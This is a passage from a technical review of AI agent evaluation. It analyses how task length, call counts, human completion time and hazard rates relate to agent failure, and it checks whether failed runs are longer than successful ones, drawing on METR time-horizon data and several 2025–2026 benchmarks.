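The wording of a request can matter more than any of this. On TRAJECT-Bench, vague wording reduces exact match from 84.6% to 44.5% for Claude 4 and from 67.6% to 13.5% for Claude 3.7, and it reduces correct final answers just as sharply. If a benchmark's longer tasks also have vaguer requests, readers could easily attribute the whole decline to length.

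Longer tasks also leave the agent with more text to keep track of. Maekawa et al. found that models often made well-formed calls with wrong or outdated values from earlier results. Restating the known values at each step raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The tasks still needed the same calls, so a good part of the difficulty had come from keeping track of earlier results. The next section covers experiments that isolate this effect more cleanly by lengthening a single task.

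### Call counts as a measure of difficulty

Many benchmarks don't specify how many calls a task requires, so researchers may instead use the number that agents actually make. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* for TravelBench, a set of travel requests from users of a Chinese map service. They treat the average number of calls across four models as a rough measure of each task's difficulty, reasoning that harder requests need more information and planning.

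GPT-5.1 scored 70.1 on all multi-turn tasks, in which the agent can question the user, but 63.2 on the 100 tasks with the most calls and 60.3 on the 50 with the most. Single-turn tasks showed a similar drop, from 74.3 to 64.9. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found a related pattern in coding agents. All 19 agents it studied took longer on tasks that fewer agents solved, although the correlations ranged from weak to moderate.

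The trouble is that observed length depends on the agents as well as the task. For one agent's run on one task, we can write

observed length = required length + extra calls − missing calls

The number of calls in a run is the number the task needs, plus any extra calls, minus any missing ones. Extra calls include repeats, detours and failed attempts, and missing calls are those the agent never reached because it stopped early. Only the number needed depends on the task alone. Wang et al. describe how repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

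Averaging over several agents doesn't remove the other two terms. On the same TravelBench multi-turn tasks, Qwen-Plus made 8,771 calls and GPT-5.1 made 4,503, so replacing one with the other would change the tasks' measured difficulty. Among coding agents, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands. Ranking tasks within a fixed group of agents reduces this problem only if the agents waste calls on the same tasks.

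The measure is also partly circular, because agents that are failing often keep trying. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. If every success took 64 calls and every failure took 120, a task that agents solve 80% of the time would average 75 calls, and a task they solve 20% of the time would average 109. The average call count would then predict the success rate only because failed runs take more calls.

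TravelBench's own test is also weakened by its grading. The model that grades the runs is told to mark down redundant calls, so a wasteful run both raises a task's call count and lowers its score. GPT-5.1 also appears to be one of the four models whose calls determine the ranking, so the test isn't independent of that ranking. Cheng and colleagues describe the call count as coarse. It probably contains some information about difficulty, but their results don't show how much of the ten-point drop comes from the tasks being harder.

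If agents give up, call counts can fail entirely to reflect difficulty. FuncBenchGen shows this because the number of calls each task needs is known. In its failed runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 1.1 to 1.3 calls on average, whether the task needed five or twenty. Combining its successes and failures gives about 2.4 calls per run on five-call tasks, 2.5 on ten-call tasks and 2.6 on twenty-call tasks, while its success rate fell from 31.5% to 7.2%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 6.0, 12.4 and 23.4. Judged only by Gemini 2.5 Flash's call counts, the three sets of tasks would seem about equally hard.

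### Human time, required length and success across agents

Human completion time doesn't depend on the agents under test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, groups tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, as were 44.4% of those that would take less than 30 minutes. Agents struggle with some things that people find easy, such as reading a crowded screen. Human time correlated more closely with the number of steps agents used than with whether they succeeded.

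Required length has a clear meaning, and it has the same advantage of being fixed before any agent runs if it comes from an author's solution or an exact search. However, it counts a routine call as much as a difficult one, and the results above show how much tasks of equal length can differ.

The most direct measure of difficulty is how often agents fail. A plain average of success rates depends on which agents took the test, so several researchers instead fit a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each agent m an ability θₘ and each task j a difficulty bⱼ, and sets

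P(agent m solves task j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bⱼ)))

In this model, an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted the model to 250 software-security tasks that each agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the strongest tier of agents had a predicted success rate of 77% (θ − b = 1.21) and the weakest tier 42% (θ − b = −0.32). On a task one unit more difficult, the predictions fall to 55% and 21%.

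The model can fit the results well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937, which means that if we pick one success and one failure at random, the model gives the success the higher probability of passing 93.7% of the time. That figure is for the results the model was fitted to, so it would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. The paper also warns that the difficulty number reflects everything that makes a task hard to pass, so a task can be rated as hard because its checker is too strict or because nobody could complete it.

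When every agent fails a task, the results show that the task is hard, but not how hard. Partial credit can help. *VeriWeb* (2025) sorts web tasks that no agent solved into difficulty levels by how much of each task the agents completed on average.

Human time and fitted difficulty seem to be closely related. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' results to predict how long tasks take people. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), it does so based on the finding that fitted difficulty, b, rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount to b. If *BRIDGE* is right, evaluators could estimate human times without paying people to do every task, although results from OSWorld 2.0 suggest that estimates for individual tasks could be far off.

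Fitted difficulty measures how hard a task is without explaining why, and required length is a possible cause of difficulty rather than a measure of it. To find out whether extra calls make tasks harder, an evaluator needs to record both, along with the number of tools, the dependence between calls and the wording of the request. FuncBenchGen comes closest to this among the benchmarks here, but its meaningless function names and silent errors make it unlike most of the work people give to agents.

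## Does the risk of failure change as a run goes on?

Agents usually fail more often on long tasks, but a lower success rate doesn't show when in a run the failures happen. The chance of failing at the next point of a task, given no failure so far, is called the hazard. It may stay constant during a run, grow as the history fills with old results and mistakes, or shrink once the agent has understood the task.

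The difference affects predictions about longer tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If its hazard is constant, it should succeed on about 6% of four-hour tasks. If its hazard falls as fast as some researchers have estimated, it should succeed on about 20%. Most of the debate concerns data in which task length is measured by how long a person needs to do the task.

### METR's time horizon

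METR is a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The length is the time a human expert takes. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. The curve has the form

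S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A constant hazard per minute of human time, meaning the time a person would take on the task, is not a constant hazard per call, because the number of calls per human minute varies between kinds of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found in *Beyond pass@1* that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. If an agent's hazard is 1% per human minute, it succeeds on 61% of 50-minute tasks of either kind, which implies a risk of 9.5% per call on a task with 5 calls and 2.5% per call on a task with 20. Human time also differs from the time the agent works. METR notes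 that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

The horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

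### From a constant hazard to a declining one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then falls exponentially, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

If the risk of failure is constant, each added half-life halves the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well overall as METR's own curves, with one fewer parameter. This suggested that success rates fall with task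 length because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

People didn't fit this pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves success for each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the gap is larger than the paper suggests.)

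In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve adds one parameter, k, to the exponential:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, all significantly below 1. The estimate for people was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for success rates when the 50% horizon is one hour.

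| Length of task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| k = 0.6 (agents) | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 41% | 31% |

A lower k means more success on long tasks but less on short ones. The effect is greatest at high reliability, where the 99% horizon is 52 seconds with k = 1 and 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. METR's data can't show which is right, so neither figure is reliable.

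### How a mixture of tasks imitates a declining hazard

A curve like METR's joins the results of different tasks, and no single task has been observed at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. The curve can therefore flatten either because the hazard falls during each task or because some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

Suppose that an agent attempts equal numbers of two kinds of task at every length. One kind has a constant hazard of 1% a minute and the other a constant hazard of 10%. The pooled hazard at t minutes is

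(0.01e^(−0.01t) + 0.10e^(−0.10t)) / (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.10t))

| Length in minutes | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 1% tasks | 100% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| Success, 10% tasks | 100% | 37% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Success, all tasks | 100% | 64% | 40% | 28% |
| Pooled hazard per minute | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The pooled hazard falls from 5.5% to about 1.6% at 30 minutes, even though each task's hazard stays constant. As with the mixture of easy and hard tasks in the previous section, the surviving runs are mostly on the safer tasks. An analyst who saw only the third row would find a 50% horizon of 18 minutes, which under a constant hazard implies 10% success at 60 minutes. The actual 28% would then look like strong evidence that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

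Ord raised this problem in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much it limits what the curve can show. Suppose every task has a Weibull hazard with the same k, but tasks differ in difficulty. A log-logistic curve with slope β can then arise from any k of at least β. With β = 0.8, the hazard within each task could fall (k = 0.9), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2), and the curve would be exactly the same. A Weibull fit likewise gives only a lower limit for the k within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that persuaded Ord.

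METR's tasks seem to differ a great deal. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. The estimates of 0.6 therefore don't show that hazards decline within tasks.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs help because they separate differences between tasks from chance within a task. In Zhao's model, the agent's chance of success on a task of length t is

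p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where Z is the difficulty of that task and s is a constant that sets the time scale. If two runs of the task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. The curve of pass^2, the chance of two successes, against length is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/k on a log₂ scale of time.

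In the mixture above, the average success rate of a single run is 50% at 18 minutes. At 9 minutes, the average chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is also 50%. Requiring two successes therefore halves the horizon, which is a shift of 1, so k = 1. The repeated runs correctly show a constant hazard, although the single-run curve suggested a falling one.

With a rising hazard, one long run is riskier than two short runs of the same total length. Less than doubling a run's length therefore lowers the chance of success as much as requiring a second run does, and the shift is less than 1. With k = 2, for example, requiring two successes shortens the horizon by a factor of only 1.41, compared with 3.2 for k = 0.6, where the hazard falls.

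The results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of k. Suppose the agent always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. A single run then succeeds 50% of the time, and two runs both succeed 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 42% of the time. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, success falls from 50% to 42% when tasks become 1.4 times as long. This is a shift of about 0.49 doublings, so k is about 1/0.49, or 2, which means the hazard rises as a run goes on.

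### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public releases of run data. TH1.0 has 170 tasks and TH1.1 has 228. They share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second release isn't an independent check of the first. The main results cover the five models in TH1.0 and the ten in TH1.1 that have a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

No model in either release had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, which would indicate a declining hazard. Zhao rightly treats this as a failure to detect a decline, not as proof that there is none. The table shows how many of the stronger models have an interval entirely below 1, which would indicate a rising hazard.

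| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks that people completed and timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

Pairs from different batches matter because runs launched together may share a cause of failure, such as a faulty server. Their outcomes then agree more often than the task's difficulty alone would explain, which reduces the shift and makes the hazard appear to rise. In TH1.0, the result holds for pairs from different batches. For example, GPT-5 has a 1/k of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. In TH1.1, only five of the stronger models had enough tasks with runs in different batches, and the intervals for Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 extend above 1.

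The TH1.1 result also depends on where the human times come from. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the tasks whose human times were measured, and 0.98 with only those whose times were estimated. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals but wouldn't by itself raise the medians. Zhao suggests that combining two kinds of task with different success curves, or errors in the recorded times, could distort the shift, but the data aren't enough to identify the cause. Random errors in measured human times would normally make 1/k too large, so they would hide a rising hazard rather than create one.

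The test still depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is known, the spread of difficulty must be the same at every task length, and the single-run curve must be log-logistic. METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun and which runs to exclude must also not distort the results. Zhao shows that the test needs these assumptions but doesn't need the hazard to have a Weibull form.

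The most doubtful assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Suppose an agent always gets the same result on a given task, and solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks because longer tasks more often need a skill it lacks. Two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as one does, so the shift is 0 and k is infinite. The test would indicate an extremely steep rise in hazard, even though the agent might have no chance of success from the first minute of every task it fails. Zhao accepts that k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time. The reanalysis therefore undermines the case for a declining hazard more than it establishes a rising one.

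### Experiments that lengthen one task

Researchers can avoid this assumption by making the same task longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, and every turn required the same operation.

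Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, which is slightly easier because the model adds a number to zero. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. A constant risk of error of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result, so this doesn't by itself show that the risk rises. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the runs went on.

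This accuracy is also not quite the hazard, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Late turns therefore include many that follow a mistake. To test whether earlier mistakes reduced later accuracy, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy fell somewhat over the run, although very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained nearly perfect.

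The error-free condition is the relevant one for the hazard of a first error, because a run that hasn't yet gone wrong has no errors in its history. That hazard seems to rise with length for the smaller models, but it stayed low for at least 100 turns for the very large ones, where most of the damage came after the first mistake. Earlier errors didn't affect Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Since most current agents use such models, past errors may affect them less than these results suggest, at least on tasks this simple.

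Past mistakes can still raise the hazard of failing the whole task, which often comes well after the first error. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model of this delay. Suppose an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing at each step. No run can fail at the start, since none has an error yet. If runs never recover from errors, the hazard rises to 1.1% after 10 steps and 2.5% after 50, and levels off at 3%. If runs with an error also have a 20% chance of recovering at each step, the hazard levels off at about 0.5%. The hazard rises in both cases even though the agent never becomes more prone to error.

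Evidence from real coding work is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that edits by the agent SWE-agent, using GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the agent, but it is equally possible that the edits that failed were harder to begin with.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, lengthened tasks within a single reply, with no tools. The models shifted every letter in a string by one place, added long numbers or multiplied strings of quantum operators. A constant error rate failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task, because accuracy fell faster than exponentially. One formula that fits well is

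success = exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the initial error rate and α is the factor by which each added item multiplies it. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, success is 81% at 50 items and 15% at 100, whereas a constant rate would predict 65% at 100.

Mixing tasks with different constant hazards can produce a declining hazard, but it can't produce this pattern, because mixing always makes the curve flatter. The pattern still doesn't show that the last items in a string are the riskiest, since a longer string might make every item riskier, including the first.

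*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored each of 400 steps separately as a small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a list of records. At each step, the model had to update a counter, process the current record and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate in processing records stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% a step. But the hazard of wrongly saying whether a code had appeared before rose from 0.19% a step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

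So the same run had one component with no observed hazard, one with a roughly steady hazard and one with a rising hazard. The hazard rose partly because later steps required a longer memory, since codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in the run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more late in the run than early on. However, it also made more false alarms on new codes, with 39 after step 200 and 1 before. Serval can't tell whether the cause was the number of steps taken, the length of the text or the number of codes to remember.

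Irrelevant text had a much larger effect. When Serval inserted a block of it before every step, the counter failed in all 20 runs. Agents often need only a line or two of a long tool result, so a hazard measured on short, clean messages may underestimate theirs.

### Is the decay geometric?

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four synthetic tasks of increasing length. A geometric curve, which assumes a constant risk of failure at each step, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The comparison covered only these three simple shapes, so the geometric curve may still describe the risk poorly.

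Only one task required tool calls. In it, the agent followed a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each node to find the next. The table gives the success rates of four models, along with the 16-step rate we would expect from each model's 8-step result if the risk of failure were the same at every step.

| Steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
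| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The three larger models did worse at 16 steps than a constant hazard predicts. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but for Qwen2.5-72B the gap is too large for chance to explain. The models are also well behind current ones, so the lengths at which they fail matter less than the shape of the decline.

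As evidence that the hazard rises, Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But the agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. Suppose that each of 30 steps carries a 2% risk of error and that every step after an error is wrong. Average accuracy is then 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten. Measuring the hazard would require leaving out the steps after the first error.

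The paper's projections don't follow from its formula. It reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step, so a geometric law gives a success rate of 0.61⁸, or about 2%, over 8 steps, while the paper projects 42%. Over 100 steps, the formula gives practically zero, while the paper projects 24%.

Mittal and Sinha also found different effects from shortening the history. When Mittal's agents kept only a recent part of their history, success fell faster with length. Sinha's models became more accurate when their history was shortened. In Sinha's task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so dropping the rest removes only distractions and old mistakes. Dropping history is riskier for an agent that may need an early search result.

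### The claim of faster-than-geometric decay

Khanal and colleagues ran the largest study to claim that success falls faster than it would under a constant hazard, with 23,392 runs of ten open-weight models. They sorted 396 tasks into four groups by the estimated time a human would need and reported these average success rates for the simpler of two scaffolds.

| Human time | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
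|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Success rises slightly in the last group. The rise is too small to mean much, but success should have fallen clearly if the hazard were constant or increasing, because the tasks in this group take people much longer. The groups contain different tasks, so they differ in difficulty as well as length.

The calculation behind the claim treats tasks in the second group as twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third as four times as long. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of tasks in the first group, which predicts 0.758⁴ = 33% for the third, but it achieved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of tasks in the first group, which predicts 0.535² = 29% for the second, but it achieved 12.1%.

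These two examples aren't typical. Under the same fourfold rule, eight of the ten models did better in the third group than a constant hazard predicts. Mistral Small, for example, should have fallen from 73.7% to 30% but fell only to 62.6%. Even Mistral Nemo did better than predicted there, with 12.1% against 8%. In the second group, six of the ten did worse than predicted, one by a fraction of a point.

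The assumed lengths are also questionable, and a single multiplier can't provide a fair baseline for both software and document tasks. Doubling and quadrupling roughly match the growth in steps across the paper's examples of software tasks, from 4–6 to 8–15 and then 15–25. They don't match human time, which grows much faster between the groups, or the document tasks, some of which need few calls however long they take a person. Between the shortest and longest groups, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

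Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed acceleration to positive correlation between errors at different steps. But as the previous section showed, such correlation makes a flawless run more likely if the error rate per step stays the same, so the paper's formula, in which correlation lowers the chance of success, is wrong. Success would fall faster than geometrically only if the error rate rose as the run went on.

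The early failures in Khanal and colleagues' data suggest that many of the longer tasks were harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% in the shortest group of tasks to 25% in the longest. Khanal and colleagues instead read this increase as a sign of correlated errors.

A better test would give agents the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task, with several runs at each length. Zhao recommends this design and adds that inserting known errors would help separate the effect of past mistakes from differences in difficulty. Neither METR's data nor Khanal's benchmark includes the same realistic task at several lengths.

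## Are failed runs longer than successful ones?

Most studies find that an agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones. This may be because a failing agent keeps trying, or because agents fail more often on tasks that take many steps anyway. A long run is a sign of trouble only in the first case. To separate the two explanations, we need to compare runs while holding the task, the agent, or both fixed, and these comparisons give different answers.

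### The usual finding

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* compared three coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported faults in open-source Python projects. It used two versions, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). Failed runs were longer on average than successful ones in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%.

| Agent and benchmark | Steps, successful runs | Steps, failed runs | Difference |
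|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | 18.5% |
| OpenHands, Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | 31.0% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | 82.5% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | 50.7% |

The study counts each thought, action and result as a separate step, so one tool call with reasoning before it makes three steps.

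Failed runs also varied more in length. On Lite, Prometheus's failed runs ranged from 33 to 691 steps, with a standard deviation nearly three times that of its successful runs. Some failures are therefore short, and a minority of very long ones raise the average.

Newer models show the same gap. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max took a median of 58 turns when it succeeded and 85 when it failed. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 17.2 steps for successful runs and 25.9 for failed ones over 2,540 runs, and failed runs were longer for each of its three main models. But none of these comparisons holds the task fixed. In the scientific tasks, the families with lower pass rates also had longer runs, as we would expect if hard tasks simply take longer.

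### One agent across tasks, and one task across agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* made both comparisons on the same 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined eight scaffolds with 14 models. Each agent attempted each task once, apart from a few missing runs.

For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs, by between 14.0% (GPT-5 in OpenHands) and 111.9% (lm-32b in SWE-agent). But the lengths overlapped a good deal. The study measures the overlap with Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the Sonar scaffold, δ is 0.434, so the failed run is longer about 72% of the time, ignoring ties. Across the 19 agents, that figure ranges from 59% to 78%.

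The other comparison is between runs of the same task. It covers the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, leaving out 29 that every agent solved and 55 that none did. For each task, the study calculated the average length of the successful runs and of the failed runs. This time the successful runs were longer on average, on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%). They averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for the failed runs, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance.

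### Why the direction reverses

A small example can reproduce both results. Suppose agents X and Y each attempt 10 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. X is stronger and takes more steps on every task, perhaps because it checks its work.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| X, easy tasks | 9 runs of 30 steps | 1 run of 32 steps |
| X, hard tasks | 5 runs of 60 steps | 5 runs of 62 steps |
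| Y, easy tasks | 7 runs of 20 steps | 3 runs of 22 steps |
| Y, hard tasks | 2 runs of 45 steps | 8 runs of 47 steps |

In every row, failed runs are two steps longer than successful ones. The averages look quite different when we hold only the agent or only the group of tasks fixed.

| Held fixed | Average, successful runs | Average, failed runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 40.7 | 57.0 | +16.3 |
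| Agent Y | 25.6 | 40.2 | +14.6 |
| Easy tasks | 25.6 | 24.5 | −1.1 |
| Hard tasks | 55.7 | 52.8 | −2.9 |
| Agent and task group | – | – | +2.0 |

With the agent fixed, the gap is far too large because most failures come from hard tasks, which take longer whatever the outcome. With the tasks fixed, the gap has the wrong sign because most failures come from Y, which takes fewer steps whatever the outcome. If e is the gap with both fixed, then

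gap for one agent = e + (usual length of the tasks it fails − usual length of the tasks it solves)

gap for one task = e + (usual length of the agents that fail it − usual length of the agents that solve it)

This gives 2 + (55.0 − 40.7) = 16.3 for agent X and 2 + (50.8 − 55.7) = −2.9 for the hard tasks.

So fixing only the task leaves differences between agents uncontrolled, and the result of the second comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates* depends on which agents took part. Like the first comparison, it doesn't settle whether failed runs are longer. If we swap the step counts in the example so that the stronger agent has the short runs, failed runs are longer than successful ones in both task groups, by 5.1 and 6.9 steps.

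In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but GPT-5 combined high accuracy with low use, and Kimi-K2 had the highest use and the lowest accuracy. Comparing only those two models, task by task, would probably show that failed runs used more tokens. The models also ranked roughly the same by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed. Much of the difference in run length between agents therefore seems to come from the agents themselves, whatever the task.

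*Beyond Resolution Rates* acknowledges that each of its comparisons leaves one factor uncontrolled, and it calls length an ambiguous signal. Its abstract, which is worded less carefully, reports that the link between length and failure reverses once task difficulty is controlled. Later papers have repeated the abstract's version. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites the reversal without mentioning that the agents differ. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) cites it as establishing that length reflects task difficulty and not the quality of the strategy. The data in *Beyond Resolution Rates* can't establish that, because no agent attempted the same task twice.

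### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

We can control for both agent and task by comparing runs of the same agent on the same task, provided at least one succeeded and one failed. For each such pair of agent and task, we could subtract the average length of the successful runs from that of the failed runs, then average the differences across pairs. Very little published evidence takes this form.

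The study by Bai and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 tasks, all in the OpenHands scaffold, and ranked the four runs by token cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The cheapest runs were therefore the least accurate, whereas the most expensive ones should have been if failing usually made a run much longer. Yet tasks that used more tokens had lower accuracy, so most of the link between cost and failure seems to come from differences between tasks.

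This evidence is limited because it covers tokens rather than calls, and one call that opens a huge file can use more tokens than ten short ones. A flat average could also hide two opposite effects, with some runs failing because they stop too early and others because they get stuck. The runs that used the most tokens did repeat more views and edits of the same files, so at least some of their extra tokens were probably wasted.

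Lee's Toolathlon data include 515 model-task pairs with both successes and failures across three runs. Lee found that the failed runs strayed further from the tools that successful runs have in common, even after adjusting for length, but doesn't report the average difference in length. In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub, and its successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same choices for five steps, fetched a web page in the wrong format at the sixth, and then made 32 more calls without success. This example shows a failing agent that keeps trying, but it is unusual, since the two runs differed in their tools more than ten times as much as the average pair.

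One reason for the lack of evidence is that an agent often gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. The other 45 tasks had both outcomes, but 24 of them had only one success or only one failure, which makes comparisons of run length on those tasks noisy.

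The necessary runs do exist, however. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses 60,000 of them on SWE-bench Verified, ten for each task and configuration, to study how much scores vary by chance. A task is useful here if its runs include both a success and a failure, and the chance of that in five runs is pass@5 minus pass^5. From the paper's figures for the model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, that is 52.9% − 15.5% = 37.4%, or about 187 of the 500 tasks. We could learn much more from an analysis of length on those tasks than from either comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates*.

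### How stopping rules create a gap

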